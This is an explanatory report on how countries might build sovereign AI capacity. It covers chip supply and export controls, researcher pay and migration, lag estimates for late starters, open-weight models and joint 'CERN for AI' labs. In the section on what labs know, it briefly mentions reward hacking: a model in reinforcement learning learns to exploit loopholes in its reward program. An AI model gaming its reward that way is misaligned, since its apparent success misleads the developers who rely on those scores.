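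Japan and South Korea import almost all their fuel, so they cannot offer cheap power. But they have old industrial sites, often with large grid connections. SoftBank's conversion of the Sharp factory near Osaka is an example. The time it saves could be worth more than the money a new campus would save through cheaper electricity.

Permits are the hardest part to compare, because local opposition can delay one project while another nearby goes ahead. They are also the part governments control most. A ministry cannot make TSMC build a factory faster, but it can choose the land, approve the plans and pay for a substation before the chips arrive. A consortium that signs an EU gigafactory contract without a grid connection could easily miss its 18-month deadline for opening.

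Zanon thinks electricity is increasingly the main bottleneck, while CNAS says it is chips. Both can be right, because the bottleneck varies by country. Saudi Arabia has sites that still need chips and tenants. Britain can import chips without a licence but struggles to connect them to the grid.

### Chips from other designers

A government that cannot get enough Nvidia chips, or does not want to depend on one company, has several alternatives.

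| Chip designer | Country | Effect on dependence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AMD | United States | Changes the supplier |
| Google | United States | Changes the supplier |
| Cerebras | United States | Changes the supplier |
| Rebellions | South Korea | Reduces dependence in part |
| Preferred Networks | Japan | Reduces dependence in part |
| Fractile | Britain | Could reduce it in part |

AMD is the easiest replacement for Nvidia, because its chips do much the same job. It has committed chips to Humain that could need as much as a gigawatt of power by 2030, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE's G42*. A second supplier gives a buyer more bargaining power over price and delivery. But buying from AMD does not protect the buyer from US export restrictions, and AMD competes with Nvidia for TSMC production lines.

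Google and Anthropic both use Google's TPUs for frontier models, so the chips are proven for that work. But they are hard to get because Anthropic has reserved so many and Google could not get enough made to meet its own 2026 targets.

Cerebras makes a single processor from a whole wafer and puts the working memory on it, so it does not need high-bandwidth memory or the CoWoS process. This avoids two of the worst shortages and may be one reason G42 chose Cerebras for its supercomputer in India. But TSMC still makes the wafers, and American export rules still apply.

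South Korea is the country best placed to do without American chip designers. Samsung and SK Hynix are two of the world's three big memory makers, Samsung also manufactures processors, and Rebellions designs AI chips that Samsung can make. Rebellions was a partner in the consortium behind A.X K1, but SK Telecom trained the model on Nvidia H200s, which suggests that the Korean chips were not yet practical for a large training run.

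Japan has a chip designer too in Preferred Networks, which also develops AI models, and Rapidus could eventually manufacture advanced processors there. Europe is further behind. Britain's Fractile is now well funded but does not own a factory, and TSMC or Samsung would probably have to make any European designer's AI chips.

Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that since January 2025 the United States has also claimed jurisdiction over advanced AI chips made anywhere in the world if their production has a sufficient link to American technology. The November rules kept this claim, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American equipment or design software, so few powerful chips are likely to fall outside it.

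The US government can also intervene before a foreign chip reaches its first customer. Manufacturers and packaging companies need a licence to hand over certain advanced chips unless the designer has "approved" or "authorised" status. A designer must apply to the US government for approved status (Federal Register, 2026). Companies from most allied countries can qualify as authorised without applying, but Israeli companies cannot, and Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for those without approval. A new Saudi chip designer would face the same obstacle.

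Domestic chips still have some value. A Korean chip that Samsung makes for a Korean ministry does not have to cross a border, and the ministry does not compete with OpenAI for it. To stop the supply, Washington would have to act against an ally's factories, a much bigger step than refusing to ship Nvidia's chips. The most realistic first use is inference, where a slower chip makes each answer more expensive but does not hold up thousands of other chips, as it would in a training run. South Korea could, for example, run its public chatbots on domestic chips and keep its Nvidia chips for training.

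## Recruiting and keeping AI researchers

A government that has chips and electricity still needs people who can turn them into a good model. Much of what those people know is unpublished. Open-weight developers release their parameters and describe the method that worked, but say much less about failed attempts. American labs publish even less. Woodward and Rogoyski count the labs' accumulated know-how among the things that "money alone does not buy".

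### What the labs know

Some of this knowledge is about running very large training jobs. When thousands of chips work together, one slow or broken chip can hold up the rest, and a badly organised job leaves most of the chips waiting for data. SK Telecom more than tripled the speed of its chips while preparing A.X K1, but an experienced team would probably have started closer to the final speed.

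Developers also have to choose how much code, mathematics and ordinary text to train on, in which languages, and what data to leave out. They test mixtures on small models and then judge which results will hold for a large one. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model attempts tasks and a program rewards good results. If the program has a loophole, the model learns to exploit it, so designing the tasks and rewards takes experience.

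Researchers also have to diagnose problems during training. If a model suddenly gets worse, the cause could be bad data, faulty hardware or a poorly chosen setting, and a wrong guess can waste days of computing. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model without having to go back to an earlier saved version.

Chinese researchers call this combined knowledge a "recipe", according to 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*. Researchers who change labs take it with them, even without documents, because they remember which experiments failed and how they fixed faults. Cheng Ye'an, who had worked on Z.ai's GLM-4.5, joined Moonshot this year and helped train Kimi K3 for coding, one of Z.ai's strengths. Some candidates reveal their team's methods in job interviews with competitors.

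A headhunter told 智能涌现 that only about 200 people in China could lead a large pretraining run (the first and longest stage of training). The number is a guess, but it makes sense that it is small, because only a few companies have enough chips to teach anyone the job, and each needs few people in charge. A country without a large cluster therefore has trouble producing people who can lead these runs.

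### Headcounts and pay

The labs don't publish how many researchers they employ. Palazzolo's organisation chart for The Information, *Anthropic*, puts the company's total staff at about 3,000 in May 2026, ten times as many as in December 2023. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* estimates 4,747 in June. OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 to 8,000 employees during 2026, according to Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors*.

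The teams behind single models are much smaller. DeepSeek credited about 150 people with research and engineering on V3, and OpenAI listed 265 authors for its o1 model. The Economist counted 483 contributors to GPT-5, including marketing and design staff. Two hundred people is therefore a realistic size for a team that trains one strong model, though not for a whole frontier lab.

Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that research staff made up a quarter to a half of the cost of developing a frontier model. The share has probably fallen since. Anthropic's staff now cost more than $100,000 per person per month (Hale, 2026, *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*). If the company has 5,000 employees, that is about $6 billion a year, or a seventh of its computing bill at the third-quarter rate. Both the staff and computing figures include the cost of serving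 customers, so they are only a rough guide to research costs.

| Employer or scheme | Pay per person | Year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta, a few leading researchers | Packages reportedly worth $100m or more | 2025 |
| OpenAI, average employee | $1.5m in shares | 2025 |
| Anthropic, average employee | Over $1.2m | 2026 |
| Chinese companies, best new graduates | 5m yuan ($750,000) or more | 2026 |
| Chinese companies, ordinary AI researchers | 2m–3m yuan ($300,000–450,000) | 2026 |
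| Britain's AI Security Institute, most offers | £65,000–145,000 ($87,000–193,000) | 2025 |
| Qiming Plan, a Chinese state scheme for returning scientists | Over 700,000 yuan ($100,000) | 2025 |

The OpenAI figure comes from Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Wilkins's *Your Jaw Will Hit the Floor When You Find Out How Much*. The same reporting puts OpenAI's share awards at 46 percent of its expected 2025 revenue, according to Al Bayan's *«ثمن الريادة».. 1.5 مليون دولار لكل موظف في «أوبن أيه آي»*. Meta's offers are less certain. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's co-founder Ben Mann both confirmed that Meta was making very large offers, but a Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus, according to Huxiu's *AI人才天价薪酬背后* (2026). Mann added that such sums were quite cheap compared with the value the companies create.

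### The cost of a 200-person team

A 200-person research team would cost $240 million a year at Anthropic's average of $1.2 million per employee. The true figure is probably higher, because the average includes support and sales staff. The same team would cost about $39 million a year at the top of the British institute's pay range.

| Programme | Money | Status | Time it could pay the team at lab rates |
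| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IndiaAI Mission, domestic models | About $210m | Approved for five years | 10 months |
| UK Sovereign AI Fund | About $665m | Partly invested | 2.8 years |
| Noetra, Japan | $2.4bn | Awarded for fiscal 2026 | 10 years |
| South Korea's frontier project | $3.5bn | Budgeted | 15 years |

These calculations include no money for chips. Most countries cannot afford such a team, and Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that a state without frontier capability should spend tens of millions of dollars a year on evaluation and talent. Japan and South Korea could afford the team but have chosen to spend their money on other things. In the published breakdown of South Korea's 2027 AI budget, nearly all the money goes to chips and data, so companies will presumably have to pay the researchers.

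A national programme doesn't have to fully match American pay, since some people will accept less to live near their family or lead their own project. Shares are harder to replace because a ministry can't offer a stake that may grow tenfold, although a state-backed company can. DeepSeek took outside money partly so that it could offer staff shares.

A longer slump in AI shares would help governments recruit researchers, because public salaries, though low, don't depend on share prices. Huxiu argues that employers set top pay by what they would lose if a competitor hired the person, and can keep paying it only while they have the cash.

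### Where researchers train and work

The best international data on AI researchers comes from NeurIPS, the field's largest conference. The think tank MacroPolo traced the careers of its authors in 2019 and 2022. The Economist applied the same method to a random sample of 600 papers from December 2025, with almost 4,000 authors. The table combines its results with older figures from Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*

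| Share of NeurIPS researchers | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First degree from China | 29% | Nearly half | About half |
| First degree from the United States | 20% | – | 12% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% | 32% |

Chinese graduates increasingly stay in China. In 2025, 68 percent of authors with a first degree from China were still there, up from about a third in 2019. American institutions still depend on those who leave. About 35 percent of their authors have a first degree from China, the same share as have one from the United States.

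China and the United States have far more lead authors than any other country. The Economist counted 2,152 in China and 1,810 in the United States, compared with 244 in South Korea, 230 in Britain, 210 in Germany and 103 in France. The EU countries together have 550. Japan has 76, India and the United Arab Emirates have 28 each, and Saudi Arabia has 10.

Conference papers are an imperfect measure of who could build a frontier model. Chinese scientists often need them for promotion, while many of the best American researchers work in labs that publish little. The figures therefore probably overstate China's position at the frontier. They are a better guide to the pool of trained people a new lab could hire from.

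American labs also struggle to keep researchers, but many of those who leave join other American labs. Meta recruited 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, according to figures from People in AI that Huxiu cites. The median researcher at Anthropic has been there for only 0.8 years, mostly because the company is growing so fast. John Jumper, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AlphaFold at Google DeepMind, joined Anthropic in June, and two other AlphaFold researchers followed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned staff that more and more people are joining for the money, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026). That trend does little to help governments that offer less money.

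### What American visa rules have changed

The United States has made life harder for foreign researchers since 2018, when it began to restrict visas for some Chinese students. Visa renewals slowed, and some researchers didn't know whether they could finish their degrees. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new applications for the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers. Anthropic spends that much on an average employee in a month, so the fee is a bigger problem for universities and small companies than for frontier labs. That year, Purdue University also withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked about its researchers' ties to China.

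Most researchers who were already established in the United States have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked there in 2019 and found 87 still there in 2025. Ten had gone to China and three to other countries. The ten included Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, so even a small outflow can matter a great deal. But Europe and the Gulf gained at most three of the 100.

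The effect of the newest rules is still unclear. Researchers submitted their papers for the December 2025 conference in May, before the H-1B fee existed. BCG (2026) found that moves between countries fell by 12 percent among AI specialists and 19 percent among people with doctorates, in data up to the end of 2025. The decline is worldwide, so it doesn't isolate the effect of American policy. It also suggests that researchers put off by the United States are not moving elsewhere in large numbers.

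### What other states have tried

China's Qiming Plan offers returning scientists the most generous known package, with large research grants and help with housing in addition to salary. Among Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad, the share who had returned rose from 12 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in 2025. The plan isn't the only reason for the increase. Researchers who had gone back told The Economist about a strong job market, interesting work and being close to their families.

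The European Commission announced €500 million in May 2025 to attract scientists from abroad over three years. That would pay the 200-person team at lab rates for about two and a half years, but the money is for all sciences. Some countries use tax breaks. The Netherlands exempts up to 30 percent of a foreign specialist's salary for up to five years. On €150,000, that saves about €22,000 a year, which may persuade someone to choose Amsterdam over Berlin but won't compete with a million dollars in San Francisco. Britain's quick visas for companies backed by its Sovereign AI Fund make it easier to hire people who already want to come.

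New institutes can do more, but slowly. The Emirati university MBZUAI, founded in 2019, has helped the UAE reach as many lead authors as India, which has more than a hundred times its population. MacroPolo credited South Korea's state-funded KAIST, founded in 1971, with training and keeping a domestic group of top researchers, while Japan lost 85 percent of its top-tier AI researchers between 2019 and 2022 and Singapore lost 65 percent. Singapore has since recovered well, with 157 lead authors in 2025. Japan has less than a third as many lead authors as South Korea, despite having more than twice its population.

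### DeepSeek's home-grown researchers

DeepSeek is the best evidence that a strong lab doesn't need people trained in America. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traced the careers of the people who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. Of the 201 authors with known employers or universities, 111 had only ever studied or worked in China. Forty-nine had a connection with an American institution, and 31 of them had spent only a year there.

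Their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution covers seven papers and 356 authors. The share with purely Chinese careers was almost unchanged, at 145 of 271. But only ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers were in this group, so foreign experience seems more common among the core researchers than the rest.

The details of the career data are unreliable because Zegart and Johnston took them from OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers that can confuse people with similar names. Their list of American institutions includes a children's hospital, a fuel-cell company and ORCID, which issues identification numbers to researchers. Some of these affiliations probably belong to other people. If so, the true share of home-grown researchers is higher than 55 percent, and the researchers may also be less experienced than their citation counts suggest. The Economist reports that none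 of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model had a foreign degree.

The DeepSeek example applies only partly to other countries. China has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe combined, according to Digital Science figures in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. DeepSeek could hire from several of the world's most productive universities and from companies that had already trained large models. The headhunter's guess implies a ratio of pretraining leaders to lead authors in China. At the same ratio, Britain and Germany would each have about 20 pretraining leaders, France 10 and India 3. The calculation is crude, but a country with only three could lose them all to one American recruiter.

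South Korea is a more encouraging example for smaller countries. It has a ninth as many lead authors as China, yet Motif, a start-up working with KAIST, trained a model that briefly ranked first among those from outside the United States and China. Researchers trained in their own country can evidently build a good model, though one some distance behind the frontier.

Europe has relied more on people who leave American companies. Mistral's founders left such companies, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, left in 2025 to found a company based in Paris. These founders brought experience they could not have gained at a European university, and private investors funded them. Governments can't order researchers to leave, but they can make it easy to start a company and offer it computing power.

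### AI models that choose experiments

AI may reduce the number of researchers a lab needs. The most direct evidence comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tested how well models decide which experiments to run. Its eight research tasks included choosing training data and fine-tuning a model. The model being tested planned each experiment and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code on a single H100. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing.

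For comparison, 24 experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task. They had recently been at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert attempt on each task, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, including the chip, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

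Opus 5.5 is sold to the public, so a small national team could use it to do work that would otherwise need many more specialists. The average Indian project's grant of 39,000 chip-hours would cover 975 attempts at 40 chip-hours each. Such runs might also help India use its idle chips.

However, the tasks leave out much of what makes experienced researchers valuable. A task that runs on one chip can't test whether someone can keep thousands of chips working. Each task also came with a clear score, whereas researchers often have to invent their own measure of progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring from an older model, Opus 5.0, its efficiency roughly halved. Models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from luck. None of the models invented a new method, but neither did the human experts, so that result is only weak evidence that humans are better.

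The same findings could favour the American labs. Choosing experiments better makes every chip more useful, and these labs have the most chips. They can also use their newest models before anyone else. Since December 2025, the models' efficiency in these tests has doubled about every three months. If that rate applied to real frontier research, a lab using a model six months ahead of its competitor's would get four times as much from the same computing power. Mistral, eight months behind, would be at a sixfold disadvantage if it used only its own models. These multiples are very uncertain, because the doubling time could be from 1.7 to 5 months and the models' final results have improved much more slowly than their efficiency.

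Labs can also pay for more AI work on each problem. Opus 5.0 appeared to choose better experiments when it had to think longer, though the gain could have been chance. The value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

If a country wants a good model some months behind the frontier, needing fewer specialists probably matters more than the labs' growing advantage, but that advantage matters more if the country wants to overtake the labs. Either way, a national team that plans its experiments with Claude still needs enough experienced people to continue with a weaker open-weight model if it loses access.

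## Can a late starter catch up with less money?

A country that starts late can spend less than the American labs did by copying their methods, building on models that other developers have released, sharing the cost with other countries, or accepting a weaker model.

### Why the same ability gets cheaper

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although better training data probably accounts for much of it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, but it does far better on a broad test of knowledge.

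Studies cited in *The Closing Window* (2026) estimate the speed of algorithmic progress at anywhere from threefold to sixtyfold a year. The low figure comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho now guesses tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold.

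The highest estimate, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), is probably too high. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that it depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could match those two with much less compute.

Even the low estimates are good news for a state with a modest budget. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a state could spend less than $10 million in 2026 to reproduce a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023. They conclude that a determined state "can always build last year's model".

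### How far behind a smaller budget leaves a country

"Effective compute" is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, and the follower has a fraction f of it. The leader had the follower's amount t years ago, when its own was Gᵗ times smaller than today. Setting Gᵗ equal to 1/f and solving for t gives the lag:

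lag in years = ln(1/f) ÷ ln(G)

In older estimates, compute grows fourfold and efficiency threefold each year, so G is 12. A follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute is then 1.9 years behind, and one with a tenth is 0.9 years behind.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) now estimates that frontier training compute is growing fivefold a year. The table combines that rate with different estimates of algorithmic progress.

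| Algorithmic progress per year | G | Lag with a tenth of the compute | Lag with a hundredth | Added each year if the follower's spending stays flat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2× | 10 | 12 months | 24 months | 6 months |
| 3× | 15 | 10 months | 20 months | 5 months |
| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 50 | 7 months | 14 months | 4 months |
| 50× | 250 | 5 months | 10 months | 3 months |

The last column accounts for improvements in chips. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49 percent more performance each year, so even a flat budget buys more compute over time. But the leader's compute grows over three times as fast. A follower with a flat budget that starts with a hundredth of the leader's compute falls to about 1/336 after one year, and at Ho's best guess its lag grows from 14 months to 18.

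A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is always one tenfold increase behind. When progress is faster, the leader made that increase more recently, so the lag in months is shorter, but the follower's model is no closer in quality.

Epoch AI estimates that frontier training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, so a programme that spends $1 billion in its first year would need to spend about $43 billion in its fourth to keep the same share of frontier costs.

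The formula fits China's record reasonably well. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) treats Chinese and open-model developers as having roughly a tenth of the leaders' compute, which implies a seven-month lag at Ho's rate. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023. The match may be partly luck, because the largest Chinese training runs have used perhaps a fiftieth of the compute of the largest American ones, which would imply a lag of a year.

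### New methods take time to spread

The formula assumes that the follower always knows everything the leader knows. Ho calls the idea that all labs have equally good methods and data "clearly false". *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that developers differ by up to 61 times in the compute they need to reach a given ability. If a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute also has methods a third as efficient, it has a thirtieth of the leader's effective compute. At Ho's rate, its lag grows from 7 months to 10.

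Copying takes time as well. A small academic team needed seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A lab that learns a new method must then train a new model, which could take another three months.

Some methods also help large developers more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that ten years of progress may have cut the compute needed for tiny models by a factor of only 20, compared with thousands for very large ones. National models are big enough to get much of this benefit. The experiments behind the estimate were far smaller than any real training run, so the exact numbers are unreliable.

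Distillation from a stronger model is the follower's best shortcut. Ho thinks it could reduce the compute needed severalfold across a broad range of abilities, but probably not by enough to make up for a tenfold disadvantage. If the reduction were fivefold, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would be only about two months behind. The follower would still need access to the leader's model, which the leader can restrict, and could not overtake the leader by distillation alone.

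A slowdown at the leading labs would help a late starter more. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, while the total computing power of newly sold AI chips grows only 2.5-fold. The labs can outgrow the chip supply for now because most AI compute probably goes to others, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Their growth has to slow once they use most of it, or if investors stop financing their losses. If the labs' compute grew 2.5-fold a year and algorithms improved tenfold, a follower with a flat budget would fall about two months further behind each year instead of four.

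### Building on someone else's model

CNAS finds that most national models with a disclosed starting point are adapted from foreign open-weight models. This saves the country the initial training run and most of the experiments before it. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of adapting a model to a national language at less than $10 million.

Building on an open-weight model can also produce a better model than training from scratch. The best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). At Ho's rate, a country that trained from scratch with a hundredth of the leader's compute would be 14 months behind. Many governments get less than they could from building on open models because Meta's Llama is still the most common starting point, even though the strongest open models are now Chinese.

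Even when a model's parameters are free, running it takes hardware. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 linked chips, which would cost about $4 million at the price per chip implied by Mistral's bank loan. A ministry can afford one such system, but a whole government would need many.

If releases stopped, countries could keep using the models they had downloaded, but a four-month lag would grow to 16 months after a year. A country that had only adapted models would need to find chips and experienced researchers before it could train a replacement. Fear of this situation helps explain why about 40 percent of the model projects that CNAS tracks now start from scratch, the highest share so far.

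Companies change their minds about openness for commercial reasons. Mark Zuckerberg called open-source AI "the path forward" in a July 2024 essay, but Meta later moved towards closed models, then said it would eventually offer open versions. Governments may intervene too. Beijing's draft export controls cover the parameters of the largest Chinese models, and in July 2026 there were reports that Washington was considering limits on the use of Chinese open models. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and Mistral signed a joint statement defending open models, while OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite case to officials, according to Axios reporting that Woodward and Rogoyski cite.

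Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store model parameters themselves and own enough chips to run the models, because a download site can close as easily as an online service. The supply of downloadable models seems unlikely to end completely, since Chinese, American and French developers would all have to stop publishing them. If Chinese developers alone stopped, Mistral's Large 4 would be the obvious replacement for a government willing to accept a weaker model.

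### A shared laboratory

Training a model costs the same however many countries use it, so governments could save money by training one together. If ten countries each had a hundredth of the leader's compute, pooling it would give them a tenth. At Ho's rate, their lag would fall from 14 months to 7.

The usual name for this idea is a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory, but people mean different things by it. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* cites a count of 14 proposals and three existing projects that use the label, some of them for testing safety instead of building frontier models. The main proposals for a lab come from researchers and think tanks:

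- The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wants the EU to spend €35 billion over three years, with trustworthy AI as the lab's main mission.
- Public AI (2025) proposes an "Airbus for AI", an international lab with public and private owners.
- Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, propose a partnership of mid-sized economies with a few core sites. The group includes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.
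- Belfield suggested in 2024 that the United States lead a joint project with its allies, starting with a pilot. This would give allies a share in the frontier but leave them dependent on Washington.

Abecassis and colleagues argue that countries without a frontier model must either adopt foreign AI and become dependent, or avoid it and be weak. They point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that number includes foreigners who now work in America and would have to be persuaded to leave.

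Their cost estimates are already out of date. They projected that the chips and other hardware in the leading computing cluster would cost $5.7 billion in 2026. The largest data centres are now approaching a gigawatt, and Nvidia's products for a site of that size cost about $35 billion. They also expected five European gigafactories by 2027, but the EU has not yet chosen who will build them.

The Centre for Future Generations had a better idea of the necessary scale. Its *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* calls for about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units, each with two Blackwell chips, to compete with the leading companies by 2026. If each chip counts as three H100s, the proposed lab would have had the computing power of 1.2 million H100s. Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, has the equivalent of an estimated 1.5 million.

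*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) estimates that a serious attempt would cost $500 billion over four years, almost ten times as much per year as the Centre for Future Generations' budget. The table gives rough estimates for the main items.

| Item | Cost over four years |
| --- | --- |
| 3 million Blackwell-class chips and 5–6 GW of data centres | $275–300bn |
| Compensation for voters, industry and host regions | $80bn |
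| Staff | $65bn |
| Buying existing companies, such as Mistral and Canada's Cohere | $25bn |
| Renting chips and taking over public supercomputers | $25bn |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13bn |
| Access to foreign AI agents | $3bn |

The staff budget includes about $3.3 million a year for each of 3,000 technical employees, nearly three times Anthropic's average. Leicht reasons that a public project would have to pay researchers cash in place of the shares they could earn at an American lab. In return, the member states would own a frontier lab that might be worth a great deal.

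Choosing the members would be difficult. Leicht would start with the EU, Canada and Australia, and doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend on the United States for their security. Washington could also offer individual members data centres and export exemptions to leave. Swissinfo reports fears in Switzerland of being excluded, since the EU already shuts non-members out of some strategic projects.

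Every member would also want some of the money spent at home. CERN's founders dealt with such conflicts through a binding treaty among 12 countries, and Science Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that the Commission's AI plans fall far short of such a treaty. Abecassis and colleagues want governments to supervise the lab but leave daily decisions to its managers. Leicht wants members to commit most of their money irrevocably.

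American opposition could end the project before it had any chips. Leicht suggests that members respond by threatening to withhold supplies that American companies need, such as ASML's machines, but admits that this is very risky. The threat would use up bargaining power that could otherwise get Europe guaranteed access to American models.

Leicht thinks the lab might deploy a frontier model within two years of launching. That looks optimistic, since a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build and the governments would have to negotiate first. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* predicts that such a lab would stay two or three generations behind unless everyone else paused. Leicht does not expect any government to pay for the project.

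### Doing without the frontier

Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026) write in *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute report, that frontier-scale capability is "neither feasible nor necessary" for most countries. They think a country is more likely to fall behind by failing to use AI widely than by lacking its own frontier model.

The most useful thing to own may be the computers that run the models. A government controls inference if it runs a model on hardware in its own country, under its own law, and nobody abroad can switch the service off. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that enough capacity for sensitive government work and critical infrastructure would cost tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score is also falling, by a factor of five to ten a year.

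Switzerland trained its own model, Apertus, from scratch, and the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents. CNAS describes this choice as accepting less capability in return for domestic control, and adds that a model below the frontier can still be useful.

The example is a stronger argument for running models locally than for training a national model. With the same confidentiality, Ticino could have used its own computers to run Llama Scout, the Meta model that its version of Apertus beat. A fairer test would compare Apertus with a Llama model adapted to the same documents. Apertus does give Switzerland a team that can train the next version without waiting for Meta.

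For everything else, the Carnegie paper recommends managed interdependence. In Joshi's version, a country builds its own strength in a few areas and relies on partners for the rest, without depending on any single one. Belli's test in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (2026) is whether a country can still change supplier, set conditions and adapt the technology. A "national" model that runs only on one foreign company's cloud would fail that test. Belli also recommends that countries buy computing power jointly, but warns that unequal partners find cooperation hard to sustain.

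Woodward and Rogoyski want important organisations to have at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, and an open-weight model at home that they regularly practise switching to. Governments should also negotiate guaranteed access to American models, with consultation before any restriction.

Guarantees may not be enough. Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI with GPS, whose civilian signal the United States deliberately degraded until 2000. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. But a rival to GPS was much easier to finance than a rival in frontier AI would be. Galileo and its Russian and Chinese counterparts together cost tens of billions of dollars, and navigation satellites stay useful without improving many times over every year.

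CNAS gives the American government similar advice. It considers full foreign adoption of American AI neither a realistic nor a wise goal, and wants Washington to make access more predictable so that allies build with American technology instead of avoiding it.

### Where the best model matters

Cyberdefence is the strongest case against settling for a model behind the frontier. Defenders can sort alerts, review code and decide which faults to fix first without a frontier model, but attackers may have better models than they do. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity, a longer lag than in general ability.

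The difference can be large on the hardest tasks. In a July test with 41 recent flaws in browser software, the best American models ran code of their choice on the target in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore call a trailing national model "a floor, not parity". They note that most successful attacks still exploit weak passwords and unpatched software. For a poor country, fixing those is almost certainly a better use of money than training a model.

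Having the best model may matter even more in research, because a discovery usually benefits whoever makes it first. The advantage is greatest in AI research. Leicht argues that a permanent follower will never have coding agents good enough to keep up, since the leaders use their best ones to build the next generation. Song and colleagues see no need for most countries to build frontier models, but they still want governments to secure access to them. In the foreword to their report, former British prime minister Tony Blair calls failing to access and use the best systems one of the greatest threats to sovereignty.

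Leicht also argues that a national lab trailing the frontier is useless whether or not Washington cuts off access to the best models. If it does, a weaker model is no substitute, and if it doesn't, importing American models is cheaper. This argument leaves out short or partial cut-offs, and the only cut-off so far lasted 18 days. A hospital or tax office could have kept working through it with a model eight months old, as long as it already had one installed.
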